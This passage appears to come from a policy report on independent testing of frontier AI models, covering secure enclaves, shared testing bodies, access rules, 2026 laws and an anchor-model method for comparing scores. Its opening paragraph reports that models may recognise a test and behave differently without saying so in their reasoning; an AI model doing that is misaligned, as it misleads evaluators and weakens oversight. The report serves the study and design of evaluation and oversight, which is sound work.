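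Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, wants to use enclaves for a different kind of test, in which outside evaluators examine a model's internals. In its design, an evaluator can record a model's internal activity, alter it to see how the behaviour changes, and trace which parts of the network handle an input. The evaluator never gets the weights, and the system restricts and monitors everything that leaves the enclave. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need white-box access because models may recognise a test and behave differently, sometimes without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) made a broader case for looking inside models in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*.

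These restrictions have to be tight because enough internal data could help someone reconstruct the model, but if they are too tight, the evaluator may miss what it was looking for. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, which proposes a similar architecture, describes the enclave technology as ready for production. The layer that would expose the internal signals still needs to be built and tested.

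McCann-Sayles and Verma report an early test of Pour Demain's approach with software from UK AISI. When the software was recording GLM-5.1's internal activity, the enclave added 33% to the running time. This figure excludes the time added by the recording itself, which prevents the chip from using its usual shortcuts. In their other setup, an ordinary run took 0.445 seconds, while a run with both the recording software and the enclave took 2.168 seconds, almost five times as long. Most of the delay came from the way the software runs the model, and the company thinks a better design could remove some of it.

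The Schnabl prototype also uses an enclave. After a test, the enclave signs a record that links the result to the fingerprints of the model, the questions and the test code, and publishes it in a public log. This record is especially useful for comparing published claims. Users can also check later that the model answering them has the same fingerprint as the one the evaluator tested.

Scores are available for this prototype, unlike for the Gemini trials. The team ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks on Llama 3.1 8B. Because memory in the enclave was limited, they used a compressed version of the model, which scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test. The uncompressed model scored 58.9% on an ordinary graphics chip. The enclave itself probably didn't lower the score, since the compressed model scored 52.6% and 48.6% in two runs outside it. But a reader who didn't know about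 the compression could have attributed the lower score to the original model instead of the enclave's limited memory.

The prototype was also expensive to run. By the team's own prices, each word cost about 22 times as much on ordinary processors as on a graphics chip, and the enclave more than doubled that, to about 48 times. The team expects an enclave on a graphics chip to reduce the overhead to about five times, and the later measurements on GLM-5.1 suggest that it could be far lower.

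With signed records like these, two evaluators could prove that they had tested the same weights on the same questions without revealing the weights or the questions. In the dispute over o3's FrontierMath score, comparing such records from OpenAI and Epoch AI would have shown immediately that both the model and the set of problems had changed.

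## Proposals for shared testing institutions

An enclave can show that two evaluators ran the same questions on the same weights, but someone still has to choose the questions, pay for the work and persuade developers to take part. Several proposals would give these jobs to a shared institution. They differ in who holds the test items, who runs the model, who sees the results, who pays and who can refuse.

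### One method for every model

In the simplest proposal, outside auditors would take over the tests that developers now run themselves and use one published method for every model. A developer would give the auditor access to a nearly final model at least a week before release and say which tests it wanted. The auditor would publish the results at release. If the developer preferred its own tools, the auditor would report two scores, one with those tools and one with the standard setup. Developers, governments and donors would share the cost so that no single funder could control the auditor.

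Having an auditor run the tests would fix the problem with SWE-bench Verified, where the tasks were public but developers ran different subsets and kept changing the tools and reasoning settings. It would do less about unequal access, because the auditor would see only the version the developer submitted. The proposal also lets developers pick the tests, but a fixed list would be better because a company could otherwise leave out the test on which its model looks most dangerous.

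Proposals usually cite Euro NCAP as a precedent. It has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Testing is voluntary, but carmakers take part because good ratings help sell cars. They first complained that the tests were too severe for any car to get the top rating, but a Volvo got it five months later. Euro NCAP has changed its tests many times since then, and it marks ratings from different periods as not comparable.

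The comparison with cars has limits. A crash tester can buy a car from a dealer, but nobody can buy an unreleased model. A carmaker that designs for a published crash test will usually build a safer car, whereas a developer that trains on published questions may get a misleading score without making its model safer. Buyers also care more about surviving a crash than about a model's result on a weapons test, so developers have less commercial reason to volunteer for testing than carmakers do.

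### A trusted holder of questions and models

Publishing a test's method doesn't make results comparable if the questions stay private. Developers could instead give their internal tests to a trusted third party, which would run them on every company's models and publish the scores but not the questions. OpenAI and Anthropic did something like this for each other in summer 2025, without an intermediary. If the third party also held the models' weights, developers couldn't see the questions during testing. All models would then be tested on the same questions with the same procedure.

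The third party would have to protect extremely valuable files. IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* summarises a plan to enlarge CAISI and give it high-security computing facilities. The plan would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run, roughly seven to 15 times CAISI's current budget. This money would also pay for security research and emergency advice to the president, so a body that only ran shared tests might cost less.

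The US government already has a partial version of a shared testing institution. Under an agreement between the US AI Safety Institute and Scale AI, the government can create tests for the company to run. Scale AI said that developers of any size could use the service and choose whether to share their results with the institute. In October 2026 the partnership published its first benchmark, DualChem, which is meant to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

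With one operator and one set of questions, the scores should be comparable. But if developers can withhold results, the results that reach the government may be more reassuring than the full set. Scale AI also sells training data to developers, which makes it less than ideal as a neutral party.

Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported in July that NIST's own common test, the AI Technology Evaluation, would grade models in selected areas on exclusive data. This is close to the trusted-holder model in how it handles the test questions, but not the model weights.

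If enclaves work well enough, no single body needs to hold both the model and the benchmark. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to do research with OpenMined, whose software ran the Gemini trials, on evaluations in which the data, model or benchmark has to stay confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) lists national security among the possible reasons for confidentiality. But the agreement does not commit any developer to a test. NIST expects the research to inform voluntary standards, and its examples of what to measure are effects on workers and productivity. They do not include whether a model can help someone make weapons.

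### Cleared assessors and accredited evaluators

The Federation of American Scientists proposes bringing outside assessors into the NSA's classified hacking test. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. These centres, which include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term research for government agencies. The appointed centres would examine the models, and cleared officials would still make the final decision. FedRAMP, the government's approval process for cloud services, works in a similar way.

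The centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the Defense Department. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. A second set of experts could catch a faulty question or an inconsistent judgement. But the government funds the centres, so they are more independent of developers than of the officials whose work they would check. The plan also wouldn't let outsiders compare more results, because the questions and scores could all stay classified.

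The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit evaluators, fund them and protect their independence. It overstates the problem in arguing that safety claims rely entirely on tests by companies or by assessors they have selected, since government institutes also test models. But a private evaluator does have reason to please a developer that can hire someone else next time. A clearinghouse that controlled evaluators' funding would weaken that incentive.

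Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. The forum represents the developers, so someone else should decide which evaluators get the money.

A proposal for the European Union, *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024), goes further towards making results comparable. The taskforce would regularly publish evaluation standards, including for reproducibility, and approve outside evaluators. It would also audit the methods and results of developers, outside evaluators and the EU's AI Office. The proposal models the taskforce on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies.

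Accreditation and independent funding make it easier to trust each evaluator, but two honest, well-funded evaluators can still publish scores that nobody can compare.

| Proposal | Who holds the items | Who runs the model | Who sees the results | Who pays | Who can refuse | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors with one method | Mostly public | Auditor | Everyone | Developers, governments and donors | Developers | Procedure |
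| Trusted holder | The holder | The holder | Everyone, for scores | Unsettled; government in the CAISI plan | Developers and test owners | Items and procedure |
| Federal research centres | Government | The centres | Cleared officials | Government | Developers | Errors by a single assessor |
| Clearinghouse | Probably each evaluator | Probably each evaluator | Depends on the evaluator | The clearinghouse | Depends on the law | Bias from developers' choice of evaluator |
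| Enclave | Each evaluator | The enclave | Whoever the two sides choose | Unsettled | Either side | Differences due to secret items, if evaluators reuse them on every model |

### Terms for access and independence

Evaluators could also get more equal access without a new institution if developers used the same rules to decide what to share. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) offer a matrix for this in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for RUSI, a British defence think tank, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The matrix lists the kinds of access an evaluator might get and rates how much each contributes to particular security risks. "High" means that an attack would be significantly harder without that access, "medium" that the access makes the attack easier, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly.

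| What the evaluator can use | Theft of the model | Tampering | Getting past safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Medium | Not rated | High | Low |
| Model internals, reading only | High | Not rated | Medium | High |
| Model internals, with changes | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Evaluation data and results | Not rated | Low | Medium | High |

The matrix helps a developer choose a precaution instead of refusing access. To reduce the risk of theft, Hurel and colleagues suggest enclaves, logs of each session and contracts that require evaluators to destroy data afterwards. They suggest credentials that expire automatically to prevent access from continuing after a test ends.

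The matrix's ratings are meant to be indicative. Google supported the project. The matrix leaves out government evaluators and models with public weights. It also rates what evaluators might do with developers' secrets but not what developers might do with evaluators' questions, so it covers only half of the mutual privacy problem. Still, two developers who used it would be more likely to give the same evaluator the same access for the same test.

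AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets out what an evaluator needs to work independently. According to Adan and colleagues, an evaluator should at least be able to prompt a model freely, and should ideally have access to the model's internals. The evaluator also needs enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results.

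SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has published its approach to applying it. SecureBio asks for the version of the model that customers will get and a version without safety filters or safety training. It tells readers which versions it tested and whether its access was sufficient, and it refuses any payment that depends on the results. Developers may ask it to redact confidential business information but can't remove unfavourable findings.

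These conditions would make individual reports more trustworthy and easier to compare, because readers would know the settings. But AEF-1 doesn't require different evaluators to run any of the same tests. Adan and colleagues add that AEF-1 assesses evaluators who already have access and doesn't explain how others could get access.

Developers are moving towards deeper but separate access. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to place independent evaluators inside their companies with privileges like those of employees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends contracts that cover access, security, independence and legal protection, and suggests rotating evaluators so that they don't become too close to a company. It also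 warns that too much developer control over evaluators' notes could make an assessment less credible.

An evaluator inside one company may learn things that no shared test could reveal. But if confidentiality terms stop evaluators at two companies from discussing their findings, nobody will know whether they used the same standard.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators record their questions, methods and access needs before starting. An arbitrator would settle disputes over access, and "insufficient evidence" would be a valid result, so a developer couldn't pass by withholding records. The developer and an oversight body would get the full report. If two reports disagreed, the oversight body could compare them and explain why. Standards bodies would get anonymous findings from many evaluations, and the public would get a statement of the result and its limits.

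### What the law requires

Industry guidance treats outside testing as optional. The Frontier Model Forum describes assessments that developers can arrange "where appropriate" to confirm their own results, try independent methods or add expertise. These purposes don't include comparing models from different developers.

The EU's code of practice commits developers who sign it to give outside evaluators sufficient access, information, time and resources. According to Tech Policy Press, it also requires independent assessment in some circumstances. But the EU was still working out who counts as a suitable evaluator in June 2026, when the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a workshop on qualifications and independence.

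The Commission may also get stronger powers to run tests itself. In April the Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed draft rules that would give the Commission access to models' weights and infrastructure, partly because such access might reveal risks that tests through an ordinary interface miss. If the Commission used that power to run the same tests on every major model, it would come close to being a trusted holder, but the power alone doesn't oblige it to run them.

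The most far-reaching US law is Illinois's SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit of catastrophic risk every year from 2028. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers. The auditing think tank AVERI supported the law. Most of the other laws and bills that Kalkar and colleagues list concern who may act as an evaluator.

| Law or proposal | Status | Outside testing | Common test? |
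|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | In use | Required of signatories in some cases | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Annual audits from 2028 | No |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | None required; the state approves evaluators | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Voluntary pilot with up to five evaluators | No, but the state sets the risk standards |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Audits twice a year by evaluators that CAISI licenses | Not specified |
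| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced July 2026 | Assessments twice a year by licensed evaluators | Possibly, through standards from CAISI |

The FRONTIER AI Act would have CAISI develop frameworks and standards for evaluations. If every licensed evaluator had to follow them, the assessments would use the same method, but they would use the same questions only if the standards specified those too. The Great American AI Act would override some state AI laws, which could leave developers with fewer sets of audit rules.

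None of the enacted laws creates a common test, so they will mostly produce more separate audits. More developers may have to give outside auditors access, which would reduce the differences caused by unequal access, but differences caused by method could grow as more auditors use their own tests. AVERI's founding framework, which MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarises, defines four levels of assurance for audits. Readers could learn from these levels how deeply an auditor had looked, but two auditors working at the same level could still use different questions.

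### Objections to a shared test

A single important test gives every developer a reason to train for it. Keeping the questions private and replacing them regularly reduces the problem, and a large drop in a model's score on new questions would be a warning sign. But a developer that knows the format can still train on similar questions. This might be harmless or even useful for a test of refusals, if the model learns to refuse dangerous requests in general. On a capability test, however, the score could stop reflecting what a determined user could get from the model, which is a good reason to keep other tests alongside the shared one.

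A central store of dangerous questions and secret weights would also attract thieves. Hurel and colleagues recall that Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the full model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Advocates of a central body can reply that it could be much more secure than many small evaluators that each hold their own copies. It could also store the questions and weights separately and bring them together only in an enclave. The objection is strongest for hazardous biology and for weights, because replacing a stolen file doesn't undo the harm, and it is weak for ordinary programming questions.

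When one operator runs a shared test, a mistake can affect every score, and nobody else may notice. FrontierMath had faulty questions for well over a year even though experts wrote them. A second team could check the answer key. Kalkar and colleagues propose sending disputed findings to another qualified evaluator, paid from a common fund. But a reviewer who sees only disputed findings could miss an error that raises every developer's score, since no developer would dispute it. Independent tests offer better protection. For example, UK AISI and CAISI reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.2 using different tasks. Replacing all separate tests with a shared one would remove this check.

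Governments are unlikely to pool their secrets. In September 2026 the White House did not want developers to share some new models even with Britain, one of the United States' closest allies, before American officials had tested them. This reluctance seems close to a decisive objection to an international store of classified questions. It is a weaker objection to a shared open-weight model, which each government could run on its own secret questions without showing them to anyone.

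Poorer countries might take part in a shared institution without control over it. Adan and colleagues distinguish between contributing content, such as tasks or translations, and deciding what counts as harm and how to score it. Kenya contributed content to the international network's exercises. Even rich members can lack control, since the EU's AI Office ran tests that others had designed. A new institution could give each member a vote on the scoring rules, the right to rerun any test and a budget for computing. Without the budget, the other rights would be of little use, because only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have adequate computing power, according to a UN estimate that Adan and colleagues cite.

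### A small shared anchor

Evaluators could get much of the benefit of a shared test while keeping most of their questions private. They would need a small set of shared items, one open-weight model as an anchor, and their own private items.

Suppose an independent body writes 50 shared questions on troubleshooting virology experiments and leaves out anything hazardous. It also chooses an anchor model, R, and publishes the prompts, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the fingerprint of R's exact file. R must answer the questions instead of refusing them. If the body has to remove R's safeguards to achieve this, every evaluator should use the same altered file.

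Two evaluators then each run R and one new model on 200 private questions of their own.

| | Evaluator 1's private test | Evaluator 2's private test |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor model R | 30% | 60% |
| New model | Model A: 65% | Model B: 70% |
| New model's lead over R | 1.47 logits | 0.44 logits |

B has the higher score, but on the easier test. Measured relative to R, A is ahead of B by about 1.0 logit. If the four scores are independent, the 95% margin is about 0.6 logits, so A's lead is probably real.

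The 50 shared questions help check this result. Both evaluators run R on them and should get about the same score, because the weights, questions and settings are identical. If one gets 50% and the other keeps getting 36% over several runs, their procedures must differ. They can then compare their logs for these questions, much as the institutes did when they disagreed about Llama's mathematics score.

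If both evaluators get 50% for R, the private results predict about 81% for A and 61% for B on the shared questions. Scores near those figures would support the link. If A got only 60%, the shortfall would be somewhat larger than chance usually produces. A might be unusually good at the topics in evaluator 1's private test, it might have trained on leaked questions, or evaluator 1 might have worked harder to get good answers from A than from R. The shared score wouldn't identify the cause, but it would show that readers shouldn't trust the ranking yet.

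The design can't correct for different model versions. If evaluator 1 has model A without safeguards and evaluator 2 has only the public version of model B, some of A's lead may come from B's refusals. Each evaluator would have to state which version it used, as is already expected under AEF-1. The link could also fail for hazardous topics, because all the shared questions are harmless. A government with classified questions could report model R's score on them, but outsiders would have to trust that its questions measure the same ability.

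Developers and governments could share the main costs, which are writing 50 questions and running one extra model. Any evaluator could refuse to take part, but readers could not then place its scores on the common scale. Regulators could include the anchor in their audits. Starting in 2028, for example, Illinois could ask every auditor to run R and let them choose the rest of the test.

The shared questions would gradually leak, since testing a closed model sends them to its developer. The independent body could replace them every year and run R on the new set to link it to the old one. R would need replacing less often, but it would eventually become too weak. If it solved only four of an evaluator's 200 questions, the margin of error on its score would be about one logit, too wide for most comparisons. The body should therefore choose a stronger open-weight model as the next anchor before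 that happens and have evaluators run it alongside R for a year.
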